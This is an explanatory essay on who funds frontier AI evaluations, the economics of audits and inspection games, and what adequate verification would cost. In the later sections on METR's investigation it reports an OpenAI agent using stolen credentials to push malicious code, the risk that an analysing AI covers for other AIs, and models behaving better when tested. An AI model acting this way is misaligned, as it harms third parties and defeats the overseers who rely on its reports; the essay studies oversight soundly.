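*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. For each of the 519 evaluations cited in them, the researchers identified which organization carried it out and who funded that organization.

Of the roughly 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, developers carried out 68%, or about 353, themselves. Outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, a little over two per card on average. The researchers call this visible layer of outside evaluators "thin". The same few organizations appear in different developers' cards, and some evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

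The funding is also concentrated, with the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly supporting the outside evaluators. Some overlap would occur by chance in any field with few funders and few organizations, so the researchers compared the actual pattern with chance allocation and found significantly more concentration. This could happen without coordination, because donors with similar worries may pick the same organizations, and a grant from one well-known funder may encourage others to follow.

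The 68% is a share of evaluations, and the share of money could be quite different, because a quick set of multiple-choice questions counts as much as a month of work by virologists. Outsiders might do fewer but more expensive tests, or developers might spend far more on each of theirs. The mapping also relies on what evaluators and funders disclose. Some system cards don't name their outside evaluators, which makes the money harder to trace, and an outside test that a developer never mentions doesn't appear in the mapping.

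About two thirds of the evaluations in system cards cannot count as outside checks, however good they are. The rest are only as independent as the organizations that run them, so it matters who funds those organizations.

### Are donors better than clients?

An evaluator that depends on a few donors can lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its work, such as a foundation changing its priorities or its founder losing money. If the same foundation supports several evaluators, they could all shrink at once, leaving developers with fewer outsiders to call on and the remaining evaluators with more work. Donations can rise quickly, as METR's growth shows, and could fall as quickly.

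Shared donors may also lead to shared blind spots. If the main funders worry most about biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI, evaluators will hire people to study those risks, leaving fewer to check claims about privacy or fraud. An evaluator may hesitate to criticize another organization that its donor supports. A donor might also own shares in a developer, which would give the evaluator an indirect reason to be lenient with that company.

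Some of the scrutiny of the field may be funded by the same small group of donors as the field itself. Transformer, which has covered CAISI's troubles in detail, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work. This isn't evidence of bias in Transformer's reporting.

The case for donor funding is that donors, unlike developers, don't usually have a product at stake. An auditor that depends on developers' fees has to ask, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, put it to CNBC, "Is my business going to dry up?" A foundation that supports AI safety is more likely to welcome an unfavorable finding, because it gives money so that problems will be found. A donor could conceivably prefer alarming results. But developers can publicly dispute an exaggerated report, while outsiders can't respond to a problem that an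 evaluator left out.

Donors are, on the whole, better payers than clients when the main danger is a lenient report. But donors cannot solve the problem of access, and they have no duty to keep paying. A public budget is steadier, as CAISI's three years at $10 million show, but the government can remove a director or stop publication. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* recommends a wider base of funders and more transparency. This seems sensible because payers have different weaknesses, and a foundation is unlikely to change its priorities at the same time as Congress changes.

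### The total beside developers' revenue

CAISI's $15 million, UK AISI's $90 million, METR's $71 million, AVERI's $7.5 million, the AI Safety Fund's $10 million and Vals AI's $40 million add up to about $230 million, a rough total that ignores the differences between kinds of money. If the leading developers' combined revenue were $100 billion a year, a round figure chosen only for scale, the total would be less than a quarter of 1% of it. At half that revenue, it would still be less than half of 1%.

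The ratio is too high in two ways. It compares several years of pledges and investments with a single year's revenue, and it counts all of CAISI's work on competition with China, UK AISI's research and Vals AI's industry benchmarks as verification. Annual spending on outside checks of specific safety claims must therefore be well below $230 million.

But the total also leaves out the EU AI Office, the budgets of evaluators such as SecureBio and Apollo Research, what Anthropic and OpenAI pay their embedded assessors, and the computing power and staff time that developers give outside testers for free. Revenue is also a poor measure of what developers can afford, since a company with large sales may spend even more on chips and salaries. The ratio cannot show whether the spending is adequate, because that depends on what good checks cost and how much harm they would prevent.

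The largest omission is probably what developers spend on testing their own models. They account for 68% of the reported evaluations, so they may well spend more than all outsiders combined. Including that money would better show how much the industry invests in safety testing, but it would not raise the amount spent on verification, because developers control the evidence from their own tests.

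## The economics of how much to check

Economists have long studied how much a government should spend on catching rule-breakers. Their models start from the assumption that a company will comply if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. The inspector then only has to check often enough to keep the expected loss above the gain.

### When cheating pays

In an essay from 1968, which came out again as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in another way. For a developer, the gain (G) might come from skipping a promised safety test and releasing a model a month early. Against this, the developer weighs the penalty (F) and the detection probability, which is the chance of an audit (a) times the chance that the audit catches the violation (d).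 A developer that cares only about its expected profit will comply if

a × d × F ≥ G.

Suppose a violation is worth $50 million to a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, and the penalty is 3% of turnover, or $600 million. The EU AI Act sets 3% as its ceiling for developers of general-purpose models. If an audit has a 40% chance of catching the violation, it costs a violator 0.4 × $600 million = $240 million on average. The $50 million gain is about 21% of that, so the regulator has to audit at least 21% of releases to make violations unprofitable. This assumes the developer keeps the $50 million even if caught. If it also had to give the money back, auditing 19% would be enough.

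An auditor with only a few days and no access to internal logs might catch the violation 20% of the time instead of 40%. The regulator would then have to audit 42% of releases. If the detection rate d fell below about 8%, even auditing every release would not deter the developer. A regulator with a fixed budget may therefore do better with a few thorough audits than with many shallow ones.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point with an example from data protection. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, and spots 80% of the faults in those, has a 32% chance of catching any particular faulty control. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to 69%. The 69% figure is correct only if the audits are independent, which seems optimistic. An auditor who missed a fault because the company withheld records will probably miss it again the next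 year.

The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. If the law capped it at $40 million, a violation would be profitable even for a developer certain to be caught. A cap of $100 million, twice the gain, would also be too low, because with d at 40% even a guaranteed audit would cost the violator only $40 million on average. Most of developers' voluntary commitments carry no legal fine, so for these F consists only of lost customers and a damaged reputation, which are hard to quantify.

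### The limits of large fines

The deterrence condition depends only on the product of the three numbers, so the regulator could apparently save money by auditing less and fining more. Becker drew this conclusion for offenders who are indifferent to risk. In the example, a $6 billion fine would cut the necessary audit rate from 21% to about 2%. A $60 billion fine would cut it to 0.2%, but the fine would be three times the developer's annual turnover.

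*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, treats a company's assets as the main limit on fines. Once a fine would take everything the company owns, raising it further adds no deterrence, so the regulator can increase deterrence only by catching more violations.

Very large fines can also make punishment less likely. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Polinsky and Shavell add that severe penalties may lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. If raising a fine tenfold made a court one-tenth as likely to impose it, the developer's expected penalty would not change.

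Another difficulty is that a company may cause more harm than it can pay for. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, with a 10% chance of a leak that would do $10 million of damage. The state could fine the firm $10 million if the tank leaks, or $1 million for using the tank, whether or not it leaks. If the state always catches the firm, both fines would deter equally well if the firm could pay them, but it may be able to pay only the smaller one.

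The gap could be much wider for AI. Suppose that releasing a model without a certain safeguard creates a one in a thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage. No developer could pay a $1 trillion fine after the disaster. A large one might be able to pay a $1 billion fine for leaving out the safeguard, but it would take an inspection to discover the omission when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

Even so, there may be room to raise fines. Polinsky and Shavell thought American fines for corporate health and safety violations were often minuscule compared with the companies' assets, and that governments could raise many fines substantially and spend less on enforcement. Where the penalty is close to zero, as it is for most voluntary commitments, raising it may be the cheapest first step.

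Polinsky and Shavell count the violator's gain as a benefit to society, so in their analysis a violation is worth stopping only if it does more harm than good. The government should then keep adding checks until another dollar of checking prevents only a dollar of net harm. This leaves some violations that do slightly more harm than good undeterred, because preventing them would cost more than the net harm they cause. That is a weak reason to tolerate a violation that saves a developer $50 million and exposes other people to $1 billion of expected harm.

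Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, found that the fine should rise to cover enforcement costs that grow with the number of violators, such as the cost of prosecuting each one. Fixed costs, such as that of a testing laboratory, do not directly affect the best fine, but both kinds of cost affect how often the authority should try to catch violators.

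### Choosing audits by lot

Auditing 21% of releases is enough only if developers cannot predict which ones. If they knew the schedule, they could behave well for the audited releases and cheat on the rest.

Part of the theory of random audits comes from lending. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analyzed a lender who must pay to check a borrower's profits. In the simplest version, the lender checks only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full, since that claim saves the borrower money. Townsend recognized that the lender could do better by checking only some of these claims, at random. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png developed this idea in 1989, showing that the best audits are generally random and that people whose reports prove truthful in an audit should get a reward.

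A developer can save money by claiming that its model falls below a danger threshold and so doesn't need expensive safeguards. A regulator could audit a random sample of the releases that come with this claim. If there are ten such releases and each audit costs $2 million, auditing three costs $6 million instead of $20 million, and developers still face a 30% chance of an audit on each release. A developer has less reason to lie when it says its model has crossed the threshold, though the regulator may still want to check that its safeguards work.

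When the budget is too small to deter every developer, spreading it evenly can waste it. With money for one audit among the ten releases, each developer would face an expected penalty of only $24 million, and all of them would gain by cheating. If the regulator announced that it would choose from only four of the releases, the developers of those four would each face a 25% chance of an audit and an expected penalty of $60 million, which is enough to deter them. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a tax office that audits people whose last names begin with certain letters. For AI, the most capable models would be a more sensible group, although the regulator would give up on deterring the developers of the others.

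### When the inspector can choose too

So far the audit rate has been fixed, but inspectors also decide how hard to work. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, compared a driver deciding whether to speed with a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain does not depend on how many people carry umbrellas, but the police will patrol less if nobody speeds. The driver and the police are therefore playing against each other, in what economists call an inspection game.

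Suppose an audit costs the inspector $2 million (c) and catching a violation is worth $100 million to the inspector (B). If a share v of releases breaks the rules, an audit brings in v × d × B on average. The inspector comes out ahead only if this exceeds the cost, which happens when v is above

c / (d × B) = 2 / (0.4 × 100) = 5%.

If fewer than 5% of releases break the rules, the inspector stops auditing. Developers then start to cheat, which makes auditing worthwhile again. If the inspector audits everything, developers comply and the audits find nothing. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, 5% of releases break the rules and the inspector audits 21% of all releases, so neither side can do better by changing its own behavior. The table shows how this equilibrium moves when one number changes.

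| Change | Share of releases audited | Share of releases that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 5% |
| Penalty doubles to $1.2 billion | 10% | 5% |
| Audits catch 20% of violations instead of 40% | 42% | 10% |
| Cost of an audit halves to $1 million | 21% | 2.5% |
| Value of catching a violation doubles to $200 million | 21% | 2.5% |
| Penalty falls to $100 million | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits and leaves the violation rate unchanged. Tsebelis proved this as a general result for games of this kind. A higher penalty reduces violations at first, but the inspector notices that audits are finding less and cuts back until violations return to their old level. According to Tsebelis, rewarding people for good behavior has the same effect. Lowering the violation rate requires audits that are cheaper or better at catching violations, or an inspector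 who cares more about catching them. The size of the penalty affects the eventual violation rate only if it is so low that even the certainty of an audit would not deter anyone, as in the last row.

False accusations make the inspector more reluctant to audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of false accusations in an inspection game for training AI models, in which one model does a task and another decides whether to audit the answer. If false alarms added an average of $2 million to the cost of auditing a compliant developer, the violation rate in the example would rise from 5% to 9.5%.

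Tsebelis's result depends on the inspector being free to audit less. Suppose a law fixes the audit rate at 22% and everyone knows it. Developers lose by cheating, so they comply, and the inspector has to keep auditing anyway. Violations fall from 5% to about zero with almost the same number of audits. A higher penalty also becomes useful again, because it allows the law to set a lower audit rate without encouraging anyone to cheat.

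Keeping the commitment to audit is the hard part. After a few years of audits that find nothing, a legislature may spend the money on something else, even though developers are complying because of the audits. Multi-year funding would make this less likely. CAISI would struggle to make such a commitment credible on its own because it depends on annual appropriations.

Committing in advance also doesn't help if the inspector has the wrong goal. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* studies an inspector who moves first and finds that rewarding inspectors increases violations. The figures above suggest one way this could happen. If the inspector announces an audit rate of 20%, slightly too low to deter cheating, every developer cheats and the inspector earns about $7.6 million per release from catching some of them. At 21%, every developer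 complies and the inspector loses about $0.4 million per release. An inspector paid only for catching violations would choose 20%, so its budget or pay should not depend mainly on how many violations it catches.

### What a clean audit is worth

A clean audit result is useful to customers and rivals, who otherwise cannot tell a true safety claim from a false one. In the inspection game, which omits this benefit, an audit of an honest developer is purely a $2 million loss.

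Suppose a customer thinks that 80% of developers' safety claims are true. If audits catch 40% of false claims and never reject a true one, a clean audit raises the customer's confidence in a claim to 87%. An audit that catches 90% of false claims raises it to 98%. The better audit is worth more to an honest developer because a dishonest competitor would pass it only 10% of the time, compared with 60% for the weaker one.

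Rivals benefit in a similar way, because a developer that could verify its rivals' safeguards would have less reason to fear that its own safeguards were putting it at a disadvantage. That fear helped persuade Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

Customers may also have to do some checking themselves. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal repeatedly with AI companies and decide when to trust a company and when to check it. It advises policymakers to keep the cost of monitoring new AI systems low, because otherwise companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

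Audits of honest developers also show that the inspector is still able to audit. In the model in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a company does not know whether its inspector has the capacity to audit properly, and it grows more doubtful with each period that passes without an audit. For example, a working inspector might have a 21% chance of auditing a developer each year, and an understaffed one only a 5% chance. A developer that initially saw a 30% chance that its inspector was understaffed would rationally raise that to 43% after three years without an audit. A regulator that skips developers with good records could therefore weaken the deterrent for everyone.

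### Regulators who need a reason to check

Recent models of AI regulation include the regulator's own costs and rewards. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, companies decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay to enforce the rules. Members of each group tend to copy whoever in it is doing best, so the model does not have to assume that people are perfectly rational.

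In the basic version, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules. Those that don't save the cost of enforcement, so enforcement dies out no matter how severe the punishment for unsafe companies. Companies then stop paying for safety, and users keep using the unsafe AI only if it still does them some good.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government pays regulators a reward for each unsafe company they catch. This can produce an endless cycle. Enforcement makes companies safe, regulators then find nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe companies return. This resembles the inspection game, except that behavior keeps swinging instead of settling at 5%.

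In the second, users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator does its job. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI, so they have a reason to enforce the rules even when every company complies. With funding worth 4 units and an enforcement cost of 0.5, the model can reach a state in which users trust AI, regulators enforce the rules and companies comply. When the enforcement cost is 5, a regulator loses money by doing its job, so the remedy fails.

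The second remedy works only if users can tell good regulators from bad ones. If the administration has stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, as Transformer reports, users have little evidence to judge by. The funding assumption also fits a regulator funded by fees from a growing industry better than one with a fixed public budget. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives each group only a few choices and does not fully capture the race between AI companies. They advise governments to build their own testing capacity and subsidize promising evaluators.

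*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) looks at private regulators that the government licenses and AI companies must hire. Each regulator can invest in good tools and staff to catch unsafe companies, or save the money and catch none. In the paper's main example, a regulator that invests has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how safe to be.

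If the government pays regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, almost none of them invest in good tools. Companies behave well whenever they face a good regulator, so a good regulator catches nobody and never earns back what it spent. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government always pays the regulator but takes the money back if it later finds an unsafe company the regulator missed. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator, divided by the chance that a bad one would lose its payment. If good tools cost an extra $1 million, the payment has to exceed $1 million when a bad regulator would always lose it, or about $1.33 million when a bad regulator would lose it only three quarters of the time.

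Vigilant incentives work much better than bounties in the simulations, though some regulators still become complacent. The scheme also needs someone else to discover what the regulator missed, so the government has to pay for a second layer of monitoring. Both models support paying verifiers for their work, even in years when they find no violations, rather than paying them by results.

Better detection can also make companies more cautious than society would like. In Bova and colleagues' model, this happens when the detection rate is well above 60% and the risk is low enough that society would prefer companies to move faster. The 60% figure depends on the model's assumptions about the race between companies, so it is not a target for real audits.

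### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that audits work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, assumes that a regulator can run a properly designed audit for a fixed administrative cost. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), about companies that have to remove people's data from their models, assumes that the auditor already knows the relevant characteristics of the model and how much data the company has to remove. Auditors of frontier developers rarely know this much. Nobody has a good measurement of d for frontier AI either, so the 40% used above could be far too high.

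In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), the company selling an AI system chooses how easy the system is to audit, which affects how much evidence of harm comes to light. A developer that keeps poor logs may therefore lower its chance of punishment without breaking any safety rule. A penalty for missing records would reduce that advantage.

The most serious omission is violations that the developer does not know about. A company that believes its safeguard works is not weighing a gain against a penalty, so the threat of an audit does not make it fix the safeguard, and the audit helps only if it finds the fault.

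This changes how many audits are worth paying for. Suppose one release in ten has a safeguard fault that no one at the company knows about, and that fixing it would prevent $200 million of expected harm. An audit with a 40% chance of finding the fault is worth 0.1 × 0.4 × $200 million = $8 million on average, four times its cost, so the regulator should audit every release. Auditing 21% of them at random, which was enough to deter deliberate cheating, would find only about 8% of the faults.

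Penalties can still encourage a developer to look for its own faults, depending on how the law defines a violation. A law that punishes only developers that knew of a problem gives them a reason not to test too carefully. Polinsky and Shavell show that under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault, the company will take the right amount of care if it can afford the fine. A developer could not afford the fine for the largest AI risks. A careful developer may also be unable to tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic found with biological weapons, and an outside auditor running the same tests would face the same uncertainty.

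## Estimating an adequate verification budget

The cost of verifying a developer's safety claims depends mainly on how many people do the work, how much computing power they use and how often they have to start again. No developer has gone through a full program of audits, so a budget has to be estimated from a few small assessments and from what other industries spend.

### What a team costs

AVERI's fundraising target offers a starting point for estimating staff costs. The target of $13 million would cover 14 staff for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*), or about $460,000 per staff-year. AVERI does not carry out audits, so its costs are only a proxy for an auditor's, but they are close to IFP's estimate of $450,000 per CAISI employee.

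Six people assessing one developer for four months would use two staff-years, which would cost about $0.9 million, excluding computing power. A permanent team of six at each of five developers would cost about $14 million a year. Ten such teams at each developer would employ 300 people and cost about $139 million a year.

A team of six could do a fair amount of verification. It could put two people on each of the three areas that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends assessing continuously: how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what restricts those agents, and whether its models behave as intended. In March 2026, a single METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. At AVERI's rate, that labor would cost about $27,000. Any remaining weaknesses are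 probably harder to find, though, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover much more, including theft of models, misuse by customers and harms such as addiction to AI. That would take several teams with different specialists, perhaps ten, as a round number.

### Compute, premises and repeat checks

Computing can cost more than labor. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face break-in, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run AI models. If all three worked full-time for the four weeks between their first visit and publication, their labor cost about $107,000, and the credits were worth nearly four times as much. By contrast, computing accounts for only about 7% of spending in IFP's model of CAISI.

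The investigation involved an exceptional amount of data, so its computing cost per staff-year makes more sense as a high estimate. At that rate, a staff-year would use about $1.7 million of computing, and the four-month assessment would cost $4.4 million instead of $0.9 million. The list price of the credits may also be higher than what it cost OpenAI to provide them.

Auditors can sometimes use computing power to make up for limited access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit with a small neural network as the auditor. They varied the auditor's size, its number of queries and its access to the audited model's internal layers. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internal layers. That access was decisive, however, for catching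 a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. The simulated auditors were too small for the results to be used to set a dollar budget, but the results suggest that more computing power is a poor substitute for access when the developer may be manipulating the evidence.

An assessor who works in the developer's offices does not need a separate secure building. American nuclear plants have to give federal inspectors rent-free office space, and an AI law could require the same of developers. The developer would still have to vet the assessors, supervise them and keep them away from unrelated work. Evaluators also need good security of their own. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes how an intruder used METR's credits for three weeks. METR didn't notice because it routinely runs experiments that large.

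The developer's staff also have to answer assessors' questions. METR's three investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. If each assessor took up a quarter of an employee's time, and that employee cost $1 million a year, answering a team of six would cost the developer $1.5 million a year, more than half the cost of the team itself. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison at the company to reduce this burden.

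Model changes add work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier examined, so an update calls for another review. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A developer that releases three major models a year and pays for a four-month assessment of each spends as much as it would on a permanent team of six. With more releases, the permanent team is cheaper, as long as it can build on its earlier work.

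METR's *Progress Report* (2026) favors periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments tied to each public release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI this way in a single exercise, and METR tentatively plans another for late 2026.

The table shows how the yearly total changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Assessors | Yearly cost |
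|---|---|---|
| One team of six at each of five developers, without computing | 30 | $14 million |
| The same, plus the developers' staff time | 30 | $21 million |
| The same teams, at $1 million per assessor | 30 | $30 million |
| One team at each of 20 developers | 120 | $56 million |
| One team at each of five developers, with computing at METR's rate | 30 | $66 million |
| Ten teams at each of five developers, without computing | 300 | $139 million |
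| Ten teams at each of five developers, with computing at METR's rate | 300 | $660 million |

The number of teams affects the budget most, followed by computing. Pay matters less, because even if it more than doubled, having a team at each developer would cost $30 million in total.

Whether $139 million is worth paying depends on how much harm the teams prevent. If the danger is a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, they would justify that budget by lowering its probability by about 1 in 7,000 each year. Anyone who takes such a disaster seriously will think that a modest requirement. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, so this calculation could justify almost any budget and does little to help choose between one team and ten.

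### Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors

Comparison with other industries provides a rough check. The amounts below are rounded and from the mid-2020s, and only their orders of magnitude matter. The last column again uses an illustrative $100 billion of combined developer revenue.

| Regime | Yearly spending | What it checks | Ratio | Same ratio for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards | About $180 million | More than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other sites | About $140,000 per site | $0.7 million for five developers |
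| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | About $950 million | Reactors that generate about $39 billion of electricity, and other nuclear activities | About 2.4% of sales | $2.4 billion |
| Audits of American listed companies | About $500 per $1 million of revenue | Company accounts | About 0.05% of revenue | $50 million |

The IAEA sends inspectors to confirm that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 200,000 "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and spends less than $900 a year on each. But nuclear material is easier to check than AI models. Inspectors can weigh uranium, count fuel rods and seal containers, whereas stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place, and no instrument can measure whether a model is safe. Treaties also oblige countries to let the inspectors in. And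 the IAEA's budget is weak evidence of what adequate checking costs, because it reflects what member countries will agree to pay, and for many years they allowed little or no growth beyond inflation.

The NRC is a closer comparison because it stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, usually at least two per site. Two inspectors at each of about 55 sites would cost about $51 million at AVERI's rate, or some 5% of the NRC's budget. Much of the rest pays for licensing, research, specialist inspections and oversight of other nuclear materials. The 2.4% in the table therefore covers a whole regulatory system, while a team of AI assessors would only verify claims. That figure also assumes an electricity price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Reactors change slowly, and engineers have studied their failures for decades, so an inspector's knowledge stays useful for much longer than an AI evaluator's.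 An inspector can also see most of what could go wrong at a plant, while one AI model may run in thousands of businesses.

Financial audits are cheap relative to revenue partly because companies have already paid for the bookkeeping. Auditors can sample invoices and compare them with bank records under accounting rules that took generations to develop. AI developers have no equivalent accounts for safety. Audit fees tend to rise more slowly than revenue, so 0.05% of revenue may be too high for a very large company. But financial audits protect investors from false accounts, which are far less dangerous than a biological weapon.

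The comparisons vary too widely to set a budget, but they make the estimates for AI look fairly ordinary. Even ten teams at each developer, without heavy computing, would cost a much smaller share of the illustrative revenue than the NRC does of nuclear electricity sales.

### Could the field absorb more money now?

Even with enough money for 300 assessors, it would not be possible to hire 300 good ones immediately. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that developers often hire them away with better offers. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, told him that teams could combine people from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity company, a safety nonprofit and a university.

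Money helps with hiring to some extent. METR credits donors, along with strong interest from candidates, for its ability to hire researchers from leading PhD programs and turn contractors into full-time employees. But if METR hires someone from CAISI, the field doesn't grow. Training and accreditation could enlarge it, though they take time. Filling 30 posts at five developers seems feasible soon, but filling 300 would probably take several years.

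Evaluators also need more notice, which a donor cannot buy. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release.

Even skilled evaluators can learn only so much from AI tests, because the methods are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become more variable as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. If a test has these faults, paying a second team to run it mostly makes the result more precise without correcting it.

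Still, immature measurement is a better reason to spend differently than to spend less. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for research and trials that would make the higher assurance levels possible. Assessors can already do some useful checks, such as reading release records, finding out who ignored a warning, or trying to get past a monitoring system. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue goals beyond the task itself, so today's methods can settle some important questions.

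A weak audit can do harm if people trust it too much. A clean result from an audit that misses most false claims should raise a customer's confidence only slightly, and a customer who takes it as proof may drop other precautions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous.

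The magazine Mother Jones raised this concern about OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors. Apollo Research, for example, will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual-property reasons. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR's earlier investigation of the break-in excluded both the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to fix the problems. METR disclosed these limits, but someone who hears only that outsiders investigated may not learn of them.

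Kalkar and colleagues propose that each verifier record what it did not examine and how those gaps limit its conclusion. These records should help careful readers, such as insurers and regulators. They will help people who see only a headline less, which is another reason to prefer a few thorough audits to many shallow ones.

The main problem for small companies is cost. The $0.9 million assessment would take about 9% of annual revenue for a company with $10 million in sales, but less than 0.005% for a developer with $20 billion. If every company had to buy one, some would leave the market and the largest developers would face less competition. Size thresholds would exempt small companies from the requirement, but a small company could still build something dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues prefer to base the requirement on risk, including how severe and reversible the harm could be. They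 point out that the same model may need no outside verification when it drafts emails but may need it when an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

Phasing in the duties would help both small companies and the verifiers they have to hire. Illinois, for instance, will not require yearly audits of large frontier developers until 2028. The delay is useful only if someone pays to train more auditors in the meantime, because otherwise the same few auditors will face a rush of clients.

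### How much can AI lower the cost?

METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that these contained as much text as 10,000 typical novels. At ten hours per novel, reading them all carefully once would take about 55 staff-years and cost $26 million, over 60 times what METR spent on credits. People would read a sample instead, but they could easily miss the few passages that mattered. METR says that without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

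The savings came with serious errors. METR reports that one of its analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. A third described how an OpenAI agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, but did not make clear that the act was malicious. When the investigators asked for a second review, another AI suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the act. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

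Checking the AI's work is expensive too. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand, and the investigators often had to defer to it. Better instructions helped somewhat, but METR still believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

Some checks on AI analysis are cheap, however. To see whether its records were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Assessors could also estimate how often the AI catches violations by planting known ones in a set of records and counting how many it finds.

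Planted violations would be less informative if the AI were deliberately protecting other AIs, since it might report the planted violations and hide the real ones. METR did most of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Using another developer's model might reduce the risk, but the company under investigation may refuse to let a competitor's system read its records. For now, it seems safer to budget for the same number of assessors and use AI to examine more evidence than to budget for fewer assessors.

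## Whether people choose to pay for enforcement: experimental evidence

Someone has to choose to fund verification, even if it would prevent more harm than it costs. Today's budgets may be small because people prefer trust to enforcement, even when enforcement would leave them better off. Economists have tested versions of this claim in the laboratory, mostly with students playing for small sums. None of the experiments described here involved frontier AI developers or had participants pay for checks on them.

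### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use a public goods game. For example, four players each receive $20 and privately decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. Each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every player, so the contributor loses 60 cents and the group as a whole gains 60 cents.

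If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $32. If nobody contributes, each keeps $20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three get $24 each and the fourth gets $44.

The players can now see what everyone contributed and pay $1 to take $3 away from someone else. The fourth player gained $12 by not contributing, and the other three can cancel that gain by spending $4 between them. If she then contributes in the next round, each of them earns $8 more than before. Enforcement is worthwhile for the three as a group, but each would do even better by letting the other two pay for it, which economists call second-order free riding. Governments face the same temptation, since a British test that finds a fault in an American model also protects people in countries that paid nothing for the test.

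The game leaves out much of what makes verification expensive. Players usually learn for free exactly what the others contributed, so the experiments measure willingness to pay for punishment more than willingness to pay for that information.

### Moving to the group with sanctions

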